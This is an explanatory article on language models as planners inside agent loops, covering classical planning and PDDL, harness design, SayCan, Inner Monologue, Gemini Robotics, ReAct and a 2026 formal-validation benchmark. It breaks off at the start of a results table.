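# Language models as planners inside agent loops

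## Planning, language models and the agent loop

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by prompting a language model for the next action, carrying out that action with software tools, and passing the results back to the model. Coding assistants work this way, and so do some research assistants and robots. Most goals worth handing over take several actions in the right order, so some part of the system has to plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal.

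Planning is a much older research subject than language models. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace it to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot called Shakey some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey's planner, STRIPS, in 1971. Planners still use its way of describing actions, which also provides an exact test of whether a plan works.

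### Planning tasks and valid plans

In a simple delivery problem, a package and a truck are at a depot, and the package has to reach a shop. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In the initial state, the package is at the depot and so is the truck. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it is possible, and *effects*, the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. This delivery needs three actions.

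| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load package at depot | package at depot; truck at depot | package in truck | package at depot |
| Drive from depot to shop | truck at depot | truck at shop | truck at depot |
| Unload package at shop | package in truck; truck at shop | package at shop | package in truck |

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, γ the transition function, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states. An action is *applicable* in a state if its preconditions hold there. The function γ takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state, or is undefined if the action is not applicable. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is *executable*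 if each action is applicable in the state produced by the actions before it, and *valid* if it is executable and its final state belongs to G.

"Load, drive, unload" is valid. "Load, drive" is executable but leaves the package in the truck. "Drive, load, unload" fails at its second action because the truck has gone to the shop without the package. If the truck starts at the shop, "load, drive, unload" fails at its first action, even though the plan is the same. Nobody can tell whether a plan is valid without checking it against the state.

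A program can do that checking mechanically. It starts from s₀, applies the actions in turn, and stops at the first precondition that fails. Finding a plan is much harder. Aiello and Georgievski describe a task with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, which allows 45 million different load actions, not counting any driving. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Ordinary problems can be much easier than the worst case, though, and *classical planners*, the search programs that look for plans, solve many practical ones. Almost all of these planners read their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that dates from a 1998 planning competition.

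The exactness of classical planning depends on strong assumptions. The planner knows the whole initial state, every action has exactly one outcome, and only the agent's own actions change the world. In a delivery problem, for example, the truck never breaks down and nobody else moves the package.

### What a language model contributes

A *generative model* produces samples, such as text, code or images, in response to a prompt. A language model is a generative model for text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that software in OpenAI's coding agent turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. The model draws each new token from a probability distribution that training has fitted to a very large body of writing.

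If asked for a delivery plan, such a model will produce something that looks like one. It will put loading before driving, because nearly everything people have written about deliveries does, and the plan will often be valid. But no step of the sampling procedure checks an action's preconditions against a stored list of facts and rejects the action if they fail. If the prompt mentions that the truck is at the shop this morning, that detail may or may not shift the probabilities enough to change the first line of the plan. Early benchmark studies, as summarised by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, found that models produced plans that looked plausible but failed validation.

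Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The written reasoning can go through the states one by one, much as a checking program would, and catch the misplaced truck. But it is still sampled text, so it makes a valid plan more likely without guaranteeing one.

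A language model can be applied more broadly than a classical planner, which requires someone to write down every action with its preconditions and effects. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) treats the difficulty of supplying such descriptions as a major objection to the classical approach in robotics. A language model takes the goal in ordinary words. It can also draft the formal description for a classical planner, a skill that Wertheim and Brafman see as clearly improving.

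### The agent loop

A plan on its own moves no truck. The smallest program that lets a language model act looks roughly like this:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    if output is not a tool call: return output
    observation = run(output)
    history = history + [output, observation]
```

A *tool call* is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model outputs a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the history as an *observation*, and the model receives the longer history as its next input. This cycle, called the *agent loop*, repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the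 user instead of a tool call.

Everything in those six lines except the call to `model` belongs to the *harness*, the software around the model. The harness builds the prompt, runs the tools and stores the state of the work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

That last job matters because the model in this loop keeps no working record of its own between calls. Codex sends the entire history with every request, so the total data it sends grows with the square of the number of steps, although caching the repeated part keeps the model's computation closer to linear. Every model also has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, input and output together, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the history passes a certain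 length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items to represent it, a step called *compaction*. In the minimal loop, the goal, the plan and the record of finished steps are all in that history, so a poor compaction could lose any of them.

No plan appears in the six lines. The model may write one out before its first tool call, or it may pick one action at a time without looking further ahead. Codex includes a tool named `update_plan`, which the model can use to record and revise a plan for the task, but the loop would run without the tool.

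### Four roles

The designer of such a system must decide who or what holds the goal, proposes actions, checks them, and carries them out. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives each job to a separate component and illustrates the division with an imagined agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When a temperature alert comes in, the goal manager turns it into a diagnosis task. The planner, a generative model, proposes a cause and a plan to fetch detailed thermal maps, simulate the battery, and reduce the vehicle's power if the simulated risk is too high. A verifier compares the proposal with known failure modes and the operator's rules. If the proposal passes, an execution gateway checks the parameters of each call and runs it. If any check fails, the vehicle's settings stay as they are and the case goes to a human.

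In the minimal loop, by contrast, the goal is a piece of text in the history. The model proposes actions, and the harness executes them without any prior check. The model can notice a mistake from the resulting observation, which is soon enough if the command only read a file but too late if it deleted one. The model also decides when to stop working towards the goal, because the loop ends when the model stops making tool calls, whether or not the work is complete.

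Researchers disagree about how much the division of labour matters. Nowaczyk argues that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", and that even the best models behave inconsistently without the right structure around them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who tested four non-reasoning models from 2024–25, found that success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent architectures. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because none of the architectures in that test had an independent checker. The "critic" in one of them was a second call to the same model, with the same history and no tools. Nowaczyk's verifier, by contrast, tests proposals against rules and limits outside the planner.

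### Offline and online planning

An *offline* planner produces the whole plan before execution begins. An *online* planner alternates between planning and acting, so each choice can take account of the result of the last action. The distinction depends on contact with the environment, so a model that drafts a delivery plan, criticises it and redrafts it ten times is still planning offline if the truck has not moved and nobody has checked where it is.

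According to Wertheim and Brafman, robots can rarely follow a fixed offline sequence of actions, because such a sequence assumes that every action has its expected result. Robot systems that use sequential plans therefore rely on *replanning*. After each action, the system updates its estimate of the state, and if the observation is not the expected one, it plans again from there. This keeps the planning problem simple, but each new plan still assumes that every action will work, so the planner has no reason to include actions to gather information.

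Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give a short proof that, in their test environment, an agent acting online can score at least as well as the same model planning offline, provided it has enough calls to carry out its plan. The online agent can read the full task description, work out a complete plan exactly as an offline planner would, and then execute it step by step. If it does worse online, the cause is therefore how it senses and commits, rather than any restriction imposed by the environment.

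The proof concerns what an online agent could do, but an actual agent may commit too early. *Planning for Contingencies*, a 1990s paper about a planner named Cassandra, describes this tradeoff. A system that acts before its plan is complete avoids preparing for events that never occur, but it may take a step that makes the goal unreachable. For example, suppose a delivery truck has fuel for only one trip. If it leaves without the package to check whether the shop is open, it can no longer make the delivery.

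### Plans as programs and plans as advice

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrasted two accounts of how an agent uses a plan. In the first, plan-as-program, a plan consists of primitive instructions that a simple executive runs as a computer runs code. The executive brings no knowledge of its own and returns control to the planner when it meets trouble, so "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". They preferred the second, plan-as-communication, in which a plan resembles advice. The agent consults it, along with everything else it can see, while deciding at each moment what to do.

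They had four objections to treating a plan as a program. Constructing such a plan becomes computationally intractable as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Events outside the robot's control disrupt the plan. The plan must spell out every detail, because the executive that carries it out is too simple to fill in any. Finally, something has to connect the symbol "A" in the plan to a particular block on the table, which can itself take a good deal of knowledge.

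They were also dissatisfied with replanning, which they compared to "waiting for your car to hit something" before you steer. A system that replans only when something goes wrong will miss unexpected opportunities. For example, someone going to the kitchen for a pen may pass another pen on a desk just outside. Such a system would still continue to the kitchen, because no precondition of its plan has failed.

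They illustrate the use of advice with a walk of about three blocks in Boston, from Agre's flat to the subway. Three people who did not know the area had a single sentence of directions, which included "cross straight over Essex then left up the hill". Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, and a fence forced a small detour that the directions did not mention. The missing sign bothered the walkers, but they all found the way.

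A walk by three people is thin evidence for a theory of planning. Agre and Chapman had also built Pengi, a program that played a video game without using plans, but it was only partly complete and, as they admitted, regularly did silly things. The walk does show that advice works only for a reader who shares a great deal of knowledge with the writer. The simple programs that executed plans in 1988 could not read directions in that way. A language model can at least try, so the designer of an agent now has a choice. The harness can run the model's plan literally, as code, or it can put the plan in the model's input as text for the model to interpret at every step. Code gives a checker something definite to examine before anything happens. With advice, the actions depend on how the model interprets it, so more of the checking has to wait until the agent proposes each step.

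The choice arises even for a small errand, such as finding the cheapest refundable Friday train from Paris to London and adding it to the calendar.

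## SayCan: a robot that asks a language model for the next step

A planner for a robot can only use movements for which the robot has a controller. A language model writing free text may suggest steps that sound reasonable but that the robot can't carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model asked how a kitchen robot would bring someone an apple. The model may reply that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. For a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none.

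Examples in the prompt help because the model tends to imitate them, but it still sometimes proposed actions the robot did not have, or wrote its steps in a form that a program could not easily split up. SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues built at Google and published in April 2022, therefore uses the model only to rate steps from a list the researchers wrote in advance, not to write a plan.

### Scoring a fixed list

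A language model can assign a probability to any given continuation of a text, so a program can use it to score a sentence without having it generate anything. SayCan has a list of *skills*, each of which is a controller for one short behaviour, with a description such as "pick up the sponge". The harness presents the user's instruction as a dialogue in which the robot's reply begins "I would: 1.", and the model computes the probability of each description as the next words. Because the model scores only descriptions on the list, the robot always has a controller for the highest-scoring one.

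A skill on the list may still be impossible at the moment. The robot cannot pick up an apple that is not there, and the language model in SayCan receives no camera images. SayCan therefore multiplies the model's probability by a second number, which comes from a *value function*. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total reward a controller can expect from the current state. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability of success. The rule is to choose the skill π with the highest value of

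p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

where ℓ_π is the skill's description, i is the instruction together with the steps chosen so far, s is the current state, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds.

For example, suppose a user reports a spill and there is no sponge in view. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Value function's estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
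| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would have chosen to pick up the sponge. With the value function included, the robot goes to find one first.

The value function works roughly like a precondition check, but it is less strict, because the robot can still choose a skill with a low value if the language model scores it far above the others. If the model had given the two skills 0.95 and 0.05, the products would have been 0.095 and 0.045, and the robot would have grasped at nothing.

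The product equals the probability that a skill advances the instruction only if two assumptions hold. A failed skill must make no progress, and a successful one must make progress with exactly the probability that the language model gave its description. The second assumption is optimistic, because the model's probability also depends on how natural the wording is. Ahn and colleagues noticed that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples biased the robot towards apples.

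The value functions also contributed less than the general description suggests. Of the main skills, only "pick up" used a learned value function, with its outputs rescaled so that raw values of 0.2 or below counted as impossible and 0.5 or above as certain. For "go to" skills, the estimate depended on the distance to a known location. For "put down", it was always 1, because the language model generally placed that step after a pick-up.

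### The loop

After choosing a skill, the harness runs that skill's controller and adds the skill's description to the robot's reply, which now reads "I would: 1. find a sponge, 2." The model then scores every skill description again as a continuation of the longer text, and the value functions use the new state. In the spill example, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it to the user. SayCan is thus an online planner that looks one step ahead, adding each line to the numbered list only when the robot is about to act on it.

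The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score. Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a fixed value of 0.1, so it scores highest only when the language model gives it a much higher probability than the other options or when nothing useful is feasible. Once the robot has delivered the sponge, for example, the model might give "done" a probability of 0.8 and "find a sponge" 0.05. If finding a sponge had a value of 0.9, "done" would score 0.08 and "find a sponge" 0.045, so the robot would stop.

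The model learned when to stop largely from the examples in its prompt. In a text-only simulation with no examples, SayCan planned 52% of instructions correctly when scoring ignored whether the plan ended with "done", but 10% when that ending was required. With the full set of 17 examples, it reached 88% on both measures.

This control over the model depends on the robot's skills, which took a lot of work to build. The researchers trained the controllers on 68,000 demonstrations, which people recorded over 11 months by steering ten robots remotely, and on 12,000 successful runs by the robots themselves.

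### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The language model was Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would carry out the instruction (planning success) and whether the robot carried it out (execution success). At least two of them had to agree that an attempt succeeded. The table gives success rates as percentages for three of the seven groups of instructions and for the whole set.

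| Instructions | Planning, mock | Execution, mock | Planning, real | Execution, real | Planning without value functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill (15) | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 | 73 |
| Dependent on the robot's situation (11) | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 | 18 |
| Many steps (15) | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 | 67 |
| All (101) | 84 | 74 | 81 | 60 | 67 |

When the kitchen changed, the planning success rate fell by 3 percentage points and the execution success rate by 14, so the controllers transferred less well than the planner. The gap was wider in an additional test with drawers. SayCan chose the right skills in all 21 runs, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks, mainly because it did not open the drawer wide enough or failed to close it.

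The value functions helped most when the right step depended on the robot's situation. In one such instruction, the robot has to put a can on the far counter and may or may not already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of the eleven instructions of this kind correctly, compared with two without the value functions. When the instructions already spelled out the steps, it planned 93% correctly with or without the value functions.

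In a second comparison, the researchers let PaLM write its steps freely and matched each one to the most similar skill on the list. This achieved 74%, compared with SayCan's 84%. The gap is smaller than the researchers imply in their introduction, where they claim that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. Based on the totals, value functions cut planning failures by about half compared with scoring alone, and by somewhat more than a third compared with free writing.

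Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value estimates. On long tasks, the model usually stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also struggled with negation, as in a request for a snack that is not an apple. A few trials suggested that the model handled negation better if it first wrote a short explanation of the request, an early use of the written reasoning that later models learned in training.

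### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan's harness added each skill to the robot's reply whether or not the skill had worked. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the text would still list "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the model would probably favour bringing it to the user next. The value functions could use the new camera image, but they estimated only what was possible next, not what had gone wrong.

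*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing reports to the language model's prompt. After each skill, a classifier compared camera images from before and after, and if it detected a failure, the harness added a line reporting it. The language model could then give a retry a high score. To avoid false reports of success, a separate model predicted which skill the robot had just performed, and the harness reported success only if the prediction matched the skill the robot had attempted. The prompt could also include a list of the objects in view.

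They compared this system with SayCan in 120 runs on a kitchen robot. In some runs, a person deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of its runs. Adding reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects as well raised it to 60.4%. Feedback helped most when the person interfered. In tasks that combined driving and handling objects, success rose from 0% to 25% with the success and failure reports, and to 75% with the object list as well. Each of these three percentages comes from only a handful of runs, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

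The 60.4% also depended on a person supplying the list of objects in the kitchen. The researchers tried two automatic detectors, and the one with better overall accuracy missed 28% of the objects.

A smaller experiment with a robot arm on a tabletop used automatic perception throughout. The researchers added noise to the arm's movements so that it would sometimes miss. The system succeeded in 20% of runs when the planner received only a list of objects at the start. The success rate was 45% when the list was updated after every step, 40% when the planner instead received reports on whether each step had succeeded, and 90% with both. All four versions used the same 1.3-billion-parameter language model as the planner, so the improvement came entirely from the information it received.

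Feedback also caused new errors. A false report of failure made the robot repeat a step it had already completed, and a false report of success left the planner with incorrect information about the kitchen. Sometimes the model ignored the feedback and chose skills involving objects that were not there.

SayCan comes close to the minimal agent loop when these reports are in its input, but the model still chooses each action from a list. ReAct, published later in 2022, let the model write its own actions as well as its reasoning.

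### Reasoning models and action models in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's current robots still separate the planner from the controller, but they no longer need a fixed list of skills. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model that divides the task into steps, calls a second model as a tool to carry out each step, and decides when the step is complete. The second model, a *vision-language-action model*, turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. It accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the planner is not limited to predefined skills.

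If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model now does some of the planning too. It divides the instruction into movements of a few seconds each and can write out its reasoning before it moves. Writing out the reasoning led to a sizable improvement in tests on tasks with several steps.

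Without a fixed list, the planner can once again generate a step the robot cannot carry out. SayCan had a separate feasibility estimate for most of its skills, but in the newer arrangement the reasoning model makes much of that judgement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether the reasoning model can predict if a task is possible, refuse unsafe tool calls, and ask a person for help when it is uncertain.

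The reasoning model also has to detect whether a step has succeeded, as Inner Monologue's success classifier did. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that Google released in July 2026, processes continuous video. It sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, with 57.4% accuracy. It did better at finding the moment when a key event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that length could still overfill a cup, and Google made these measurements itself. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

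Execution also remains a bottleneck. Google DeepMind (2026) adapted a smaller action model, which runs on the robot itself, to two unfamiliar robots. The model's best success rates were 53.3% on one and 75.6% on the other, up from 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version.

Other researchers have tried reversing the roles. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, an action model. The action model proposes a sequence of movements, and Astra reviews and corrects it before the robot moves. This worked substantially better than using one model alone or letting the action model run without review, but the frequent reviews used many tokens. Reviewing longer sequences at a time reduced token use.

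General-purpose models can now also control a robot without an action model. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a two-armed robot on two benchmarks without any robot training. It had no ready-made skills and wrote its own programs for perception and geometry as it went. The researchers re-examined every failure in 204 trials and attributed fewer than half of them to the model.

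Astra's results without an action model depended heavily on retries. On RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot arms, its success rate was 81.9% when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the official number of steps, roughly three times its rate under the official limit. But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also finds that the model often struggles to tell whether an action has physically succeeded. Safety, mechanical wear and time also restrict how many extra attempts a real robot can make.

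## ReAct: planning one step at a time

SayCan's language model could only rate steps that people had written in advance. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had the same model, PaLM, write its own actions and let it write out its reasoning between them. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Many of today's tool-using agents run a very similar loop, and researchers still use ReAct as the baseline when they test more elaborate methods.

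### Thoughts that change only the context

Suppose an agent has received the observations o₁, …, o_t and taken the actions a₁, …, a_{t−1}. Its *context* is the whole history so far:

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The agent draws its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives each action in a set A a probability that depends on this context. In a text game set in a house, A contains commands such as "go to cabinet 1". ReAct enlarges the set to

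Â = A ∪ L

where L contains every piece of text the model could write. A member of L is a *thought*. After an action from A, the environment returns an observation. After a thought â_t, nothing outside the model changes and no observation comes back. The only effect is a longer context, c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

The thoughts a model writes stay in its context and affect every later action. If the model has just written "the pan still needs cleaning", it is more likely to go to the sink than if the same fact appeared only somewhere in twenty lines of observations. The model can use thoughts to divide the goal into parts, pick out the useful line of a long observation, keep track of finished steps, or change its plan after a surprise. A wrong thought also stays in the context and makes further mistakes more likely.

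ReAct has no separate plan for a program to execute or inspect. Any plan is scattered through the model's thoughts, and the model may follow, revise or ignore it. This is close to the plan-as-communication view that Agre and Chapman preferred, with the model both writing and reading the advice.

PaLM had no training in this format, so Yao and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. They solved a few tasks by hand and typed their thoughts alongside each action. The prompt had six examples for one set of questions, three for another, two for household tasks and one for shopping. In the question-answering examples, every action had a thought before it. In the longer tasks, the model could write either a thought or an action at each step.

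### The train task as a transcript

The errand from the first section was to find the cheapest refundable Friday train from Paris to London and add it to the calendar. A ReAct agent might handle it as follows (the tools, trains and prices are invented).

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need Friday's trains and their prices. | `search_trains(from="Paris", to="London", date="2026-10-16")` | Lowest fares: 08:10, €79, Flexible; 11:10, €95, Flexible; 15:10, €140, Business |
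| 2 | The 08:10 is cheapest. "Flexible" sounds refundable, but I should check. | `get_fare_terms(fare="Flexible")` | Free exchanges. No refunds. |
| 3 | So neither Flexible fare will do. I need to search for refundable fares only. | `search_trains(from="Paris", to="London", date="2026-10-16", refundable=true)` | 11:10, €118, Refundable; 15:10, €140, Business |
| 4 | The 11:10 at €118 is the cheapest that qualifies. | `add_event(title="Train to London", start="2026-10-16 11:10")` | Event created. |

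The model then writes an ordinary message to the user, and the loop ends.

Only the observation in step 2 is unexpected. A model that had to write the whole plan at the start might have written "search, take the cheapest Flexible fare, add it to the calendar", which would have put the wrong train in the calendar. But the ReAct agent could have made the same mistake. If its second thought had been "Flexible fares are refundable", its next call would have been `add_event`, and the calendar would have accepted the 08:10 without an error. Acting one step at a time lets the model check an assumption but doesn't ensure that it will.

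### From prompt format to structured tool calls

In the original question-answering experiments, the model wrote each action as a line of text in a fixed format. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish[answer]` ended the run. The model learned these formats only from the examples in its prompt, and the harness had to recognise them in the model's output.

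Current harnesses describe the tools instead. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, connected a language model to a planning simulator with seven tools. One tool executes a single action, and others return the current state, list the actions possible in it, and reset the problem. The model connects to them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. At the start, it receives each tool's name and description, and the declared type of every input and output.

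The loop is the same as in 2022, but tool descriptions have replaced the examples, an ordinary message to the user has replaced `finish[answer]`, and reasoning models write thoughts because of their training. Yao and colleagues saw an early sign that training could teach models to do this. Their two smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three simpler kinds. After the two models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four methods for both, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one.

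Declared types let the harness reject a malformed call before running it. If `search_trains` requires a calendar date, for example, the harness can refuse the argument "Friday". But this checks only the form of the call, so the harness would still accept `add_event` with the non-refundable 08:10.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with versions of its prompts that left out either the thoughts or the actions. Two of the tests, HotpotQA and Fever, are sets of questions that the model could research on Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two articles, and Fever asks whether an article supports or refutes a claim. The other two tests are ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The table gives the percentage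 of correct answers or completed tasks.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, scored slightly lower than reasoning from memory. To find out why, the researchers read 200 runs, half of them successful. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, often because the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and unhelpful search results caused another 23%. The best results came from trying ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking a majority vote over 21 attempts from memory, which raised the score to 35.1%.

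ReAct's advantage was much larger in the household game, where a task can take more than 50 steps. The 71% comes from the best of six prompts, though, and the average was 57%. Even the worst prompt, at 48%, did better than the best one without thoughts. Without thoughts, the model failed to divide the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the house. Restricting the thoughts to the state of the environment and what remained to be done, in imitation of Inner Monologue, lowered the best score to 53%.

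On the shopping site, ReAct succeeded on 40% of 500 instructions and human experts on 59.6%. The experts looked at far more products and reworded their searches more often.

All these figures come from a 2022 model that had to learn the task from a handful of examples. Thoughts helped in that setting, but the figures don't establish whether the model used them to plan.

### What the examples contributed

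In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) suspected that the agent was mostly copying its worked examples. In the original ALFWorld prompts, both examples were of the same task type as the one the agent had to solve. For example, an agent that had to put a bottle of soap in the bathroom had just read two solutions to other "put" tasks. Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment with four newer models, changing one aspect of the examples at a time. The table gives success rates as percentages.

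| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by text with no information about the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

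When both examples came from another type of task, the success rate fell almost to zero, even though the house, the commands and their effects stayed the same and the types of task share most of their actions. When GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and had to put two objects there, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Replacing household words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but had little effect on GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

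By contrast, all three GPT models did better when the example thoughts came in one block at the start than when they were interleaved with actions, and none lost more than a few points when the thoughts had no relevant content. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct succeeded because the examples resembled the task, which led the model to retrieve and adapt a solution from the prompt.

That conclusion is well supported for the examples but less so for the thoughts. Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% (34 of 60 tasks) to 30% (18 tasks) when the thoughts lost their content, which is hard to explain if the content never matters. The experiment also kept the loop. When the thoughts moved to the start of the examples, the agent still took one action at a time and read each observation, so the results are not evidence against acting step by step.

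A designer could partly avoid the problem by including one example of every type of task. The three models with large enough context windows scored about as well with six examples as with the original two. Current agents mostly get tool descriptions and no examples, which removes this weakness from the prompt. The same weakness may now come from examples in the training data, which a researcher can't remove to rerun the test.

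### A test with hidden formal models

Success rates alone do not show whether an agent planned well. An agent may reach its goal after an illegal step, or fail because of one bad step in an otherwise sound plan. The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, gave the models only a description in ordinary prose, and used a validator to check every action against the PDDL.

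The tasks come from five domains, ten from each. Three domains are standard in planning research: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-handed robot, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The researchers gave the objects in these domains random names to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution. They invented the other two domains, assigning internet traffic to servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. Two tasks in each domain have no solution. In one delivery task, for example, the destination city's only truck is missing. The shortest valid plans for the other 40 tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

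Offline, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. The researchers tried six prompting strategies:

- *Direct* prompting simply asked for the plan.
- *Chain-of-thought* prompting asked the model to reason step by step first.
- *Plan-and-Solve* asked for a sketch of the subgoals first.
- *Step-Back* asked for a list of the constraints first.
- *Self-Refine* had the model criticise and redraft its plan. The criticism covered only mechanical faults, such as unknown names.
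- *Tree of Thoughts* generated several beginnings of a plan, scored them, and continued from the best two.

Online, the model could call tools to query the environment or act on it. A query might return the rules, the list of objects or the current state. An action returned only an acknowledgement, so an agent had to make a separate query to see the result. If an action's preconditions did not hold, the episode ended in failure. The agents' instructions warned them of this and advised them to query the state when unsure.

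One of the three online architectures was plain ReAct. Another adapted *Reflexion*, a 2023 method in which an agent writes down a lesson from a failed attempt and keeps it in its context for the next. Here a failure ended the episode, so the adapted version could learn only within one attempt, and it wrote a lesson after each malformed call. The third added the critic described in the first section, which reviewed each proposed action before it ran. Testing four models with each of six strategies on 50 tasks produced 1,200 offline episodes, and the three architectures added 600 online ones.

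### Why acting should be no worse

The proof from the first section gives an online agent a simple way to match any offline planner P. The agent queries the environment for P's task description, runs P internally, and executes its plan π one action at a time. If P declares the task unsolvable, so does the agent. The environment starts in the same state and follows the same rules as the offline validator, so if π is valid, every action works and the final state satisfies the goal. If π is invalid, P scores zero, and the agent cannot score lower.

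The agent also needs enough calls. With c queries to obtain the description, |π| actions and one final submission, the condition is

c + |π| + 1 ≤ K

where K is the maximum number of calls. In this benchmark c = 4. For a solvable task whose shortest plan has L* actions, K is 20 or 3L*, whichever is larger. The three-action delivery plan from the first section would need 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 calls out of 20. Every successful offline plan in the experiment met the condition, and an agent following a shortest plan could even have checked the state before each action.

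In the benchmark, a few queries reveal all the relevant facts, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The argument also depends on these two features, and the train errand has neither. Fares can change between the search and the booking, and an agent may not know in advance which terms it will need to look up.

### Results of the test

Every model nevertheless did worse online. The table gives success rates on the 40 solvable tasks as percentages.

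| Model | Direct, offline | Best strategy, offline | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
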